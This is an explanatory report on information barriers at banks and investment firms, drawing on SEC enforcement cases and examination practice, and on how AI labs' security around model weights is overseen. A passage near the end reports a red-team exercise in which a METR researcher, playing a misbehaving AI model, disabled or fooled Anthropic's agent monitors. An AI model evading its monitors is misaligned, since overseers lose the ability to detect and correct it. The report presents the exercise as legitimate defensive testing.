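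The case ended in December 2025 without proof that anyone had misused the data. Virtu Americas accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a permanent court order not to break Section 15(g), according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). It admitted nothing, and the SEC dropped every other claim, including one that Virtu had misled its customers, which a judge had allowed to proceed in August 2024. The National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) notes that lawyers for both sides agreed at that hearing that no earlier court decision settled what Section 15(g) required in such a case. A trial might have clarified how strict a barrier has to be.

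### Tips from people entitled to the secret

Morgan Stanley's case involved block trades, which are private sales of large numbers of shares. A bank typically buys the shares slightly below the market price and resells them to investors. If news of the sale gets out beforehand, other traders sell, the price drops and the seller gets less. Morgan Stanley therefore advertised its discretion and showed potential clients slides about leaks at rival banks.

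Pawan Passi ran the desk that bought the blocks. Between June 2018 and August 2021, he and a subordinate told favoured hedge funds about upcoming sales, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024). The funds shorted the stock, selling borrowed shares in the hope of replacing them more cheaply, and then bought the replacements from the block. Morgan Stanley benefited because it had buyers lined up before it risked its own money.

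In the spring of 2021 an investment firm wanted to sell about 10 million shares in the shipping company Star Bulk. A colleague warned by email that the seller was "VERY focused on confidentiality". On 17 May Passi told a hedge fund's founder about the planned sale. The fund, which had never traded Star Bulk before, began selling it short that day and had sold about 1.35 million shares by 24 May. On 20 May the price fell 6.8%, perhaps partly in reaction to the company's results. The seller was suspicious and asked Passi whether the bank had leaked the plan. He denied it, according to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*.

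Morgan Stanley bought 10.63 million shares on 24 May and made about $3.7 million by reselling them. Each 1% off the price would have cost the seller more than $2 million. The same seller offered another block in June, and Passi leaked information about that sale too.

Morgan Stanley had suitable rules. Staff generally needed the seller's consent before they approached investors, and had to wall-cross investors before sharing inside information with them. Passi and the subordinate received training on these rules every year, but bypassed them by telephone, mostly on lines that the bank didn't record. Even a recording might not have exposed the leaks. When a hedge fund trader asked in June 2018 what to focus on that night, the subordinate replied, "How is your store of cold weather jackets". The trader took this to mean the clothing company Canada Goose and made about $760,000.

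Morgan Stanley's internal barrier also failed. The desk that negotiated block purchases was on the private side, but it often asked public-side traders how much a block was worth. When a sale had to be registered with the SEC, the desk wall-crossed these traders, which barred them from trading the shares. It typically skipped this step for other sales, leaving them free to trade. Some of them sold a stock short while the desk was negotiating to buy a block of the same stock.

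The bank's monitoring flagged one such position from February 2021, but compliance staff did not review the alert until January 2022. They decided that nobody could have traded on inside information during market hours because the block was sold overnight, but the desk had been negotiating the sale on both days when the traders built their position. The SEC did not find that these traders had used the inside information, but it faulted the bank for being unable to tell whether they had.

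Several people noticed that something was wrong. One seller told Passi that the price of iHeartMedia shares "smells fishy" and called off the sale. A public-side colleague asked why the same investors were ready for every block, and Passi blamed another bank. Morgan Stanley rewrote its rules after learning that the Justice Department was investigating. Staff must now log every conversation with a potential seller in a database, and they need approval before talking to investors about the company whose shares might be sold.

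In January 2024 Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million, and Passi $250,000, according to the SEC (2024), which also restricted Passi from working in the industry. The misuse is proven, since the bank accepted responsibility in an agreement with prosecutors. The fraud was lying to the sellers, which was easier to prove than insider trading by the funds.

### Informal meetings

From 2006 to 2011, Goldman Sachs's research analysts met the firm's traders in weekly "huddles" to suggest shares that might soon rise or fall. From January 2007, the analysts also phoned about 180 favoured clients with these ideas, hoping the clients would trade more through Goldman.

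The analysts published ratings such as "buy" and "sell". A change of rating can move a share price, so Goldman's policy was to tell all clients about a change at once. But an analyst who planned to change a rating could hint at it in a huddle. The SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman, Sachs & Co* (2012) describes an analyst who had already proposed downgrading a company in July 2008. The script for that week's huddle listed the company among those the analyst expected to be "under pressure", and the downgrade followed the next day.

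Goldman could have dealt with this by barring analysts from discussing any share whose rating they were already preparing to change, but it had no such rule. Compliance staff drafted a policy on huddles in 2007, but the firm never adopted it. Analysts could freely share "short-term" ideas, but nobody had defined the term, and some thought it could cover eleven months.

Compliance staff missed hundreds of the huddles. Those who monitored trading did not know which shares the huddles had covered, and their software raised an alert only when a trade was extremely profitable. The threshold was $650,000 for one of Goldman's own accounts and $3 million for a busy client. The software still produced 740 alerts between November 2008 and May 2011, and staff closed all but one after a limited review. When a junior analyst wrote in a colleague's evaluation that some clients knew of rating changes "ahead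 of the event", nobody followed it up.

Goldman began sending compliance staff to the huddles more regularly in August 2009, after a press report about the meetings and the start of official investigations. In April 2012 it agreed to pay $22 million, split equally between the SEC and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, according to FINRA's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. Fined $22 Million for Supervisory Failures*.

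The SEC did not find that any analyst had leaked a rating change. It counted hundreds of changes within five business days of a huddle that mentioned the share, but many would have followed a mention by chance, because seven huddles a week with up to 20 shares in each could cover 140 shares. Goldman kept too few records to check whether there were more changes than chance would explain. A 2007 internal review looked for notes on 20 huddle ideas and could not find them for 15.

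### Advisers and creditor committees

Investment managers have to maintain similar controls, and they often receive confidential information from companies in financial trouble. When a company may be unable to repay its debts, its biggest lenders form a committee to negotiate with it. The committee hires a financial adviser, who signs a confidentiality agreement and studies the company's private figures. If the adviser accidentally reveals some of this information to a lender that is still trading the company's bonds, the lender may have inside information without realising it.

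Marathon Asset Management joined such a committee in 2020. The adviser signed its agreement with the company in October, but Marathon put off signing one until 5 November so that it could keep trading. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Marathon Asset Management, L.P.* (2024), Marathon bought bonds with a face value of €94 million between September and 5 November, compared with about €35 million in the previous six months. During that time, its analysts received reports from the adviser and discussed strategy with the trader.

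Marathon never asked how the adviser kept private information out of those reports, and had no procedure requiring staff to ask. The reports didn't make this clear, because a note on them listed their sources as public information and facts "disclosed by the relevant company(ies)", which could mean either a press release or a confidential briefing. Marathon paid $1.5 million in September 2024. The SEC did not allege misuse, and some of the purchases came before the adviser had signed anything.

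Sound Point Capital Management came closer to misusing confidential information. It was one of a group of lenders to a media services company, and around 27 June 2019 some of its staff learned that the company needed a rescue. Sound Point also managed collateralised loan obligations, which are pools of company loans that investors buy in slices. On 30 July it sold parts of the riskiest slices of two pools containing the company's loans. The bad news became public the next day, and the loans lost more than half their value. The parts Sound Point had sold fell by about 11%, or $685,000, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Sound Point Capital Management, LP* (2024).

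Sound Point's compliance department had approved the sales, although it already knew about the company's troubles. The firm's policy banned trading in a company's own securities on inside information but did not mention pools that held the company's loans, and the firm had no check on the contents of each pool. Sound Point had been thinking of reducing its holdings for several weeks before 30 July, but it could easily have started after 27 June, so this is only weak evidence of an innocent motive. One buyer threatened to sue, and Sound Point refunded about $350,000.

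In August 2024 Sound Point agreed to pay a $1.8 million penalty. The loan industry's trade association, LSTA (2024), noted that neither this case nor Marathon's involved insider-trading charges. In December 2024 the SEC charged Silver Point Capital in a case over Puerto Rico bonds (Bond Case Briefs, *SEC Charges Silver Point Capital with Policy Failures*, 2025). The SEC alleged that the firm had failed to monitor a consultant who sat on creditor committees, but again did not allege misuse of nonpublic information (Private Equity Law Report, *SEC Charges Fund Manager With MNPI Failures Related to Consultant*).

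### Moving from the regulator to the bank

Most barriers are meant to stop secrets from getting out. A bank that hires from a regulator or a competitor also has to stop new employees from bringing in their former employer's secrets, as does an AI lab that hires from a rival.

Rohit Bansal joined Goldman in July 2014 after seven years at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks. The New York Fed's ethics office had told him in writing not to work before February 2015 for a particular bank he had supervised. He gave Goldman the notice, but Goldman assigned him to that bank anyway, according to *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in ‘revolving-door’ case*.

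Bansal also obtained about 35 confidential documents from a former colleague at the New York Fed, Courthouse News reported. The scheme collapsed after Bansal circulated confidential material at Goldman. By November 2014 the firm had fired two employees (Fortune's *Goldman fires staff for leaking confidential N.Y. Fed information* (2014)).

Controls failed at both the New York Fed and Goldman. The friend at the Fed had legitimate access to the documents but broke its rules by handing them over. Goldman ignored the notice it needed for a conflict check. Keeping Bansal away from the client would have removed most of the reason for the theft, though it would not have stopped it.

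In its 2015 settlement with New York's financial regulator, Goldman paid $50 million and stayed out of some advisory work for three years. It also had to admit that an employee had stolen confidential information and that managers had failed to supervise the employee, according to Investment Executive. Bansal pleaded guilty to the theft.

The problem went beyond one recruit. In August 2016 the Federal Reserve (2016) fined Goldman another $36.3 million because staff had used confidential supervisory information in presentations to win business. The Fed found that Goldman's policies and training on such information had been inadequate since at least 2012.

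### What the pattern suggests

| Case | Control that should have worked | What went wrong | Misuse | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtu | Personal logins limited by job | Missing, the SEC alleged | Not alleged | $2.5 million |
| Morgan Stanley | Wall crossing | Bypassed by senior staff | Admitted | $249 million |
| Goldman huddles | Ban on discussing shares with a rating change pending | Missing | None found | $22 million |
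| Marathon | Checks on the committee's adviser | Missing | Not alleged | $1.5 million |
| Sound Point | Checks on loans inside each pool | Missing | Left undecided | $1.8 million |
| Goldman and the New York Fed | Conflict check on a new employee | Ignored | Admitted | $50 million, plus $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve |

Controls were often missing because a firm had changed its business without updating its rules. Virtu had merged databases after buying a firm, and Goldman had created a new kind of meeting. Sound Point was applying a policy about companies' securities to pools of loans. A firm could find many such gaps by reviewing its barriers whenever it starts a new activity, instead of waiting for the annual review.

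Where the right rule did exist, the people who broke it had every reason to know it. Tighter access controls would not have stopped Passi, who needed the information to do his job. A bank can make tips like his riskier by recording calls and comparing them with clients' trades, but only if someone reviews the results promptly. Morgan Stanley and Goldman both had alerts that staff reviewed late or barely at all.

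The penalties may also be too small. Morgan Stanley made $138 million on the 28 trades that the SEC counted, and paid $249 million. On those figures alone, leaking would have been profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeded about 55% (138/249). Patel and Putniņš put the chance of prosecution for insider trading before takeovers at about 14%. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out legal costs, lost clients and the damage to Passi's career, and the bank's leaders did not choose to leak. But it helps explain why such a profitable desk got so little scrutiny. Fines have not reliably prevented repeats either. Goldman had already paid in 2003 over secrets from outside consultants, and the SEC had sanctioned Morgan Stanley in 2006 for four years of neglected surveillance.

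These cases are weak evidence of which breaches are most common, because some kinds are much easier to detect than others. An examiner can find a shared password years later, while a hint over dinner leaves no record. If banks had 100 breaches through shared passwords and 100 through private conversations, and regulators discovered 40 of the password breaches but only 4 of the conversations, shared passwords would appear to have caused ten times as many breaches.

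The mix of cases also depends on what regulators choose to pursue. Cases over weak procedures are easier to win than those over insider trading, but the SEC's current leadership has often avoided them in favour of traditional fraud cases, according to the National Law Review. A fall in barrier cases over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence that the barriers have improved.

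## How regulators inspect bank barriers

Regulators can check a bank's barriers without waiting for a leak. Examiners from the SEC and FINRA visit firms, read their records and test whether staff follow the written rules. The examiners' findings usually stay confidential, so the public sees only occasional summaries and the cases that end in a penalty.

### Choosing a firm

The United States had about 3,400 registered brokers in March 2024, with 625,000 registered staff, according to Acuris' *SEC Risk Alert Discusses Broker-Dealer Exam Selection, Scoping and Document Requests*. The SEC can't examine them all every year, so it looks for the riskiest. Orrick's *SEC’s Division of Examinations provides guidance on broker-dealer examination process* (2024) lists some of the SEC's criteria, including a firm's disciplinary problems, tips and complaints about it, and the time since its last examination.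 KPMG adds press coverage and whether the firm holds customers' cash or securities. SEC staff also search large data sets for signs of risk, as freewritings.law notes.

FINRA examines each of its member firms at least once every four years, but a broker with a clean record and no complaints may go a long time without an SEC examination.

### What the firm hands over

An examination usually begins with a written request for documents. The SEC published a sample list in June 2024, according to Cozen O'Connor's *A Helpful Reminder for Broker-Dealers Subject to Examination by the SEC* (2024). Firms generally get two weeks to respond, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026), which leaves little time to reconstruct missing records.

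Brokers know which records to keep because NASD and the New York Stock Exchange set minimum standards in 1991. *Securities Markets* (1991), a report published that August by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the standards were clearly defined. *Investment Banking Compliance* (Sacks and Blau, 2023) describes the required records of lists, wall crossings and investigations. Many firms also keep access logs.

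| Record | What it shows | What an examiner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies | Who may have confidential information, and how | Whether the rules cover everything the firm now does |
| Watch and restricted lists | When and why the firm added or removed each company | Whether it added the company as soon as its bankers learned of the deal |
| Wall-crossing records | Who received confidential information, and when | Whether anyone reviewed that person's later trades |
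| Access logs | Who opened files or entered restricted areas | Whether anyone outside the deal team got in |
| Trade investigations | The security, start date, accounts and outcome | Whether staff had a good reason to close the case |

### Testing the records

To test the barrier around Alder's bid for Birch, an examiner could start by checking how soon the control room put Birch on the watch list after Alder first told its bankers about the bid. The examiner could then compare the people who opened the deal files with the official deal team, and read what compliance staff wrote about each suspicious trade.

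A large bank has too many records for examiners to read them all, so they take samples. The earlier leak formula also gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one faulty record, where p is the share of faulty records and n is the sample size. If 2% of a bank's wall-crossing records are faulty, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.

However, examiners can't find unlogged crossings by sampling the wall-crossing log. They have to start with other records, such as emails between bankers and traders, and check whether the log has matching entries. Morgan Stanley's block-trading desk often asked traders about a sale without wall-crossing them, so its log could have been accurate for every crossing it contained and still have missed those conversations.

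Examiners also interview staff. When inspecting a barrier, they would want to speak to the control room, the heads of banking and trading, and the administrators who set file permissions. SEC examiners do not record these interviews or consent to firms recording them or using AI note-taking tools, according to WilmerHale's *New Handbook, Familiar Playbook* (2026). People may speak more freely as a result, but if a manager later denies having admitted a problem, the SEC has only the examiner's notes to show what was said.

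### From a finding to a penalty

The SEC described the remaining steps in a handbook published on 1 October 2026, which replaced a 2023 brochure. Examiners hold an exit conference, where they discuss possible faults and the firm can correct misunderstandings. If they still think something is wrong, they send a deficiency letter, and the firm typically has 30 days to reply. The SEC must tell the firm the outcome within 180 days after examiners have finished their visit and received all the records they requested.

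Many examinations end with the firm promising to fix the problem. If the problem is serious, examiners can refer it to the SEC's enforcement lawyers, who can demand documents and sworn testimony. Before recommending charges, these lawyers usually give the firm a chance to argue against the charges, through the Wells process. The SEC gave firms more rights in this process in 2026, according to JD Supra's *SEC Revises Enforcement Manual for the First Time Since 2017*.

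Inspection and enforcement can take years. Virtu told examiners about its shared passwords in 2019, the SEC sued in 2023, and the case ended in December 2025.

### The 2012 review of 19 brokers

The SEC's fullest public account of brokers' barriers still seems to be a staff report from September 2012. It was the agency's first comprehensive statement on the subject in more than two decades, according to Shearman & Sterling (2012). The SEC examined six of the largest brokers, while FINRA and the New York Stock Exchange examined 13 others. FINRA's group included smaller firms that arranged private sales of public companies' shares (Pinedo, *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, 2012).

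*Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020) quotes SEC staff's finding that the brokers they examined had generally dealt with the concerns from the SEC's 1990 study. The brokers had more formal training and better records of wall crossings, and their compliance staff were more involved in deciding what went on the watch list.

Casual conversation was the hardest problem. Private-side staff often talked informally to people who traded or sold shares, and firms thought these conversations were too frequent to record. They told staff not to reveal secrets and relied on them to report their own mistakes. According to Proskauer, the SEC staff worried about this but made no recommendation. That was honest, since a rule requiring bankers to log every casual conversation would soon fail.

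Other gaps were easier to fix. Some firms recorded that a trader had received confidential information but never looked closely at what the trader did next. Some did not monitor senior managers who had such information. None of the firms had a way to detect confidentiality agreements that employees made orally or by email without telling the control room. Some firms' email reviewers checked who had sent a message but not its contents, or skipped the emails of compliance and IT staff, who can see confidential information from across the firm.

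Firms also paid too little attention to outsiders. Some did not review trading by institutional customers, retail customers or affiliated fund managers. Others overlooked confidential information that employees learned on creditor committees or other companies' boards, a weakness that appeared again in the Marathon case 12 years later. Banks often let potential investors read deal documents in online data rooms. They logged who opened each document, but did not always keep the logs after the deal closed, and had no formal procedure for removing access from investors who dropped out.

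SEC staff praised firms that monitored which employees opened confidential files and checked that only authorised people had key cards and network permissions. They also praised systems that automatically told the control room about a new deal, so bankers didn't have to remember to do it. Some firms looked for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that bought shares in several companies on the watch list. Others checked trades in credit default swaps and options as well as shares, because a trader with inside information can profit from any of them.

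Experienced examiners made these judgements, but the staff did not measure whether firms with the recommended practices had fewer leaks. The staff also mostly wrote that "some" or "most" firms had a problem, without giving numbers, so readers cannot estimate from the review how common each weakness was.

The report is not law, though Shearman & Sterling warned that examiners might cite it in deficiency letters. Financial Planning's *Broker-Dealers' Private Information Not Private Enough* said that in 2012 the SEC's staff planned to keep reviewing firms' informal practices. Nothing as broad has replaced the report. The SEC issued an alert in 2022 about investment advisers' handling of inside information, and Britain's FCA reviewed how investment banks control confidential information in 2015. The SEC's newer guidance for brokers is mainly about how examinations work. Its latest priorities,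 announced on 23 October (SEC, 2026), include brokers' supervision and trading practices but do not mention information barriers. The list is not exhaustive, so examiners can still check them.

### Penalties without proof of misuse

The SEC penalised brokers for weak barriers alone long before the Virtu case. In 2008 it brought a case against the investment bank Chanin Capital without identifying any improper trades, according to Sacks and Blau. The FCA has similar powers, and in 2022 it fined Citigroup's London trading business about £12.6 million for gaps in the firm's systems for detecting market abuse.

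This rule is sensible because a firm controls most of the evidence. If regulators had to prove misuse, a bank that kept no wall-crossing records would be safer from punishment than one that kept good ones. The rule also lets regulators act before customers lose money.

Some paperwork is essential to inspections. The 2012 staff report asked firms to write down briefly why they had closed each trading alert, because a note that someone had "reviewed" a trade gave examiners no way to judge the review. The usual objection is that inspections reward paperwork itself. A firm that expects examiners to ask for training certificates will produce them whether or not its bankers have stopped sharing confidential information. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said that examinations should not be a "gotcha" exercise, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Division of Examinations’ Fiscal Year 2026 Priorities* (2025).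 The objection has some merit, and a firm that forgot to date a form does not deserve a large fine.

### Comparing who knew with who traded

Bank regulators have an unusual advantage, because they can compare records of who knew a secret with records of who traded. If trading in Birch before Alder's announcement looks suspicious, FINRA can ask both companies and their advisers when the talks began and who knew about them. It can also get Birch buyers' names from brokers, and it often sends these names to the companies and advisers to ask whether their staff recognise any.

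Few insiders trade in their own names, so investigators look for relatives, friends and former colleagues among the buyers. Some matches will be innocent. Suppose 100 people knew about the bid, and each knows 200 different investors, or 20,000 in total. If 20,000 of the country's 100 million investors bought Birch shares in the previous two weeks, about four of those buyers would know an insider by chance. That is few enough to investigate individually. An investigator would be more suspicious of someone who had never bought Birch before and had just put half their savings into it.

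Britain's FCA can make the same comparison using insider lists and the trade reports that firms send it by the end of the next working day. Firms must also report suspicious trades and orders.

The method fails if a firm ignores what the comparison shows. A broker at Wells Fargo Advisors learned from a customer that a private equity firm planned to buy Burger King, and made $175,000 by trading on the news. When the deal became public, the firm's compliance staff noticed that the broker had traded within the previous ten days and worked in the same city as Burger King. The broker, many of the broker's customers and the buyers were also Brazilian. According to Barrack and colleagues, compliance staff closed the review without investigating further.

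Wells Fargo was up to ten months behind with such reviews. It kept no record of those that found nothing, so the SEC could not tell whether staff had examined a trade carefully, briefly or not at all. In 2014 the firm paid $5 million. It admitted that it had given the SEC an altered document about the Burger King review, which shows that examiners have to consider whether a firm's records are genuine.

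### How much examinations miss

The SEC now expects to examine fewer firms. Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026) collected the figures below from the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan* (2026). The broker figures include examinations by FINRA and other self-regulatory bodies. The staff numbers are full-time equivalents in the SEC's examinations division.

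| Fiscal year | Brokers examined | Investment advisers examined | SEC examination staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 53% | 13% | 1,066 |
| 2026 | 45% (estimate) | 9% (estimate) | 942 (budgeted) |
| 2027 | 45% (estimate) | 11% (estimate) | 952 (requested) |

At these rates, regulators would examine a broker about every two years on average, and an adviser such as Marathon or Sound Point about every nine to eleven years. The GAO found that 14% of the SEC's examination staff left in fiscal 2025, and experienced examiners are hard to replace quickly.

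An examination may also skip the barrier and cover money laundering or customers' cash instead. Suppose a broker has a 45% chance of being examined in a given year, one examination in three tests the barrier, and the test has a 64% chance of finding a fault. Examiners then have about a 10% chance of finding a given fault that year. The one-in-three figure is a guess, but any plausible value leaves many faults undiscovered for years.

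Some leaks leave no record to examine. Merrill Lynch used squawk boxes (loudspeakers) to announce customers' large share orders to its traders. Some of its brokers put an open phone line next to a speaker and sold access to outside traders, who traded ahead of the customers. Merrill had no written policy on who could have a squawk box. An examiner could have found that weakness, but file and login records would not have revealed the phone line. The firm paid $7 million in 2009.

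The SEC's own internal barrier was meant to keep its enforcement lawyers away from the staff who advised the commissioners on how to judge cases, but the SEC discovered that enforcement staff could open confidential memos written for the commissioners. Its examiners investigated. According to Dunshee (2023), they interviewed more than 250 current and former staff and considered over 500,000 pages of emails and attachments and 25 million rows of access logs. The SEC dismissed 42 pending cases in June 2023. No routine bank examination is nearly this thorough, so one that finds no violations is much weaker evidence that nobody opened a restricted file.

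Examiners' own paperwork is also sometimes incomplete or late. The SEC's inspector general reviewed 501 examinations of investment advisers and found that 70 had incomplete records of communications with the firm. In 81 examinations, managers gave the required approval for fieldwork an average of 54 days late.

Other sources of evidence fill some of these gaps. Trade surveillance continues every day between examinations and can reveal a leak the firm never recorded. But it can do so only if someone trades on the leak, and Patel and Putniņš estimate that most insider trading before takeovers still goes unprosecuted. Officials began scrutinizing Goldman's huddles around the time of a press report about them. Barrack and colleagues thought Wells Fargo's compliance failures would probably not have received close attention if its broker had not traded on the Burger King secret.

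A whistleblower can report a conversation that no log contains. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. In a case as large as Morgan Stanley's, that could mean $25 million to $75 million, enough to tempt even a well-paid trader to report a colleague. But the SEC still has to investigate the tip, and it is bringing fewer cases. It brought 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases, but a lower number might make traders more willing to leak secrets.

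## Who checks an AI lab's barriers

AI labs have no equivalent of the SEC's examiners. California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require the largest developers to protect model weights or explain how they do so. The American laws rely mostly on what the companies write about themselves. Some labs have also voluntarily begun to let in outside evaluators.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", so it must cover insiders. But the law sets no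 minimum standard, and a company could comply by accurately describing weak controls.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped promising to resist sophisticated insiders and published its reasons in a changelog. SB 53 would have required little more. Because companies choose their own promises and can be penalized for breaking them, the law gives them a reason to promise less.

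SB 53 gives no official the right to visit a lab, read its access logs or test its controls. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a lab that lost its best model to a foreign government might have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state until someone was injured or killed.

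The law's whistleblower protection partly makes up for the lack of inspections. A developer can't punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

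SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who saw an executive bypass the approval system for weights might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53 to the government, including a lab's failure to follow its published framework. SB 53 does not list METR or any other private evaluator as a recipient of protected reports.

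### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's wording on weights and insiders, but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. It also keeps California's condition that a theft must cause death or injury to be covered. An early draft on the New York State Senate's website would have covered theft of or unauthorised access to weights if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That was a better rule, because officials could have acted before anyone used the stolen model.

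The choice of regulator is more promising. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department fined Goldman $50 million over documents taken from the New York Fed, so it already knows how to examine a bank's controls. The new office can make rules, and large developers pay its administrative costs. If its powers extend that far, the office could require labs to keep the kind of records that brokers keep. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

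The office is still very small. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that it got its first full-time employee in September 2026. It opened registration for developers in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which adds that a law in Illinois will follow in 2027. On 17 November, New York's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

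### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

The security chapter is much more specific than the American laws. A developer has to state which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders. It should keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, restrict access to the people and software that need it, and review those permissions periodically. It should also check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could reach the weights. If someone steals the weights, the developer has five days to report the theft, whether or not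 anyone was hurt.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the EU AI Act to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, either itself or through outside experts. It could ask for a lab's access list, but the Act sets up no routine visits to check that the list is right. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million fine.

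| Law | Who checks | What they can see | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Much the same, plus disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million |
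| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents needed to judge compliance, and the model itself | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Most labs had described their security before these laws applied. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and found that 11 covered the security of model weights. But too few people are able to check whether the labs' descriptions are true.

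### Bills before Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block individual models it judged dangerous, but would not set binding federal safety standards for labs in general. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would come too late to protect weights stolen during training.

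The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It comes closest to bank examination, because an evaluator on the premises could watch how staff actually get access to a model. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months.

All three would leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks a federal law should set a minimum that states can mostly exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

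### Certificates, hired hackers and outside reviews

Labs can also pay an outside firm to check their security. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The auditor tests this on samples of records. ISO 27001, a common certification, covers how a company manages security risks in general.

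A company chooses which systems an audit covers. A certificate for the service that stores customers' conversations doesn't show whether the research computers that hold an unreleased model are secure. A customer would have to read the full report to find out what the auditor examined, and companies usually share that report only under a confidentiality agreement.

In a penetration test, a company pays hackers to try to break in. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to have outside experts simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders. A penetration test is much better evidence than a certificate, because the tester tries to get past the barrier. But the lab picks the testers and the targets, and can keep an embarrassing result to itself.

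Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and must approve the reviewer, and Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly. Their approval matters because a company that picks its own reviewer may prefer a lenient one.

Such reviews mostly assess documents. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR based its October 2026 review of the August report's misalignment section only on the internal version of that report. For its separate November review of the section on automated research, METR also had extensive other private data. A careful reader of such material can find a gap in the company's argument, but would probably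 not notice an account that still had access it should have lost.

A METR researcher got much closer to a real test by working inside Anthropic for several weeks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the researcher played a misbehaving AI model and tried to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The exercise tested defenses against AI agents, not human thieves, but it revealed weaknesses that Anthropic's own description of the monitors might not have mentioned.

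### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) included embedded evaluation among five principles for federal legislation. He had already committed Anthropic to it voluntarily in September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff.

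The case for this kind of access is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which an outsider can't judge by testing the finished model.

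Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It is also working with Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but it pays Accenture itself. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. New York already solves part of this problem by charging developers for its new office without letting them choose the staff.

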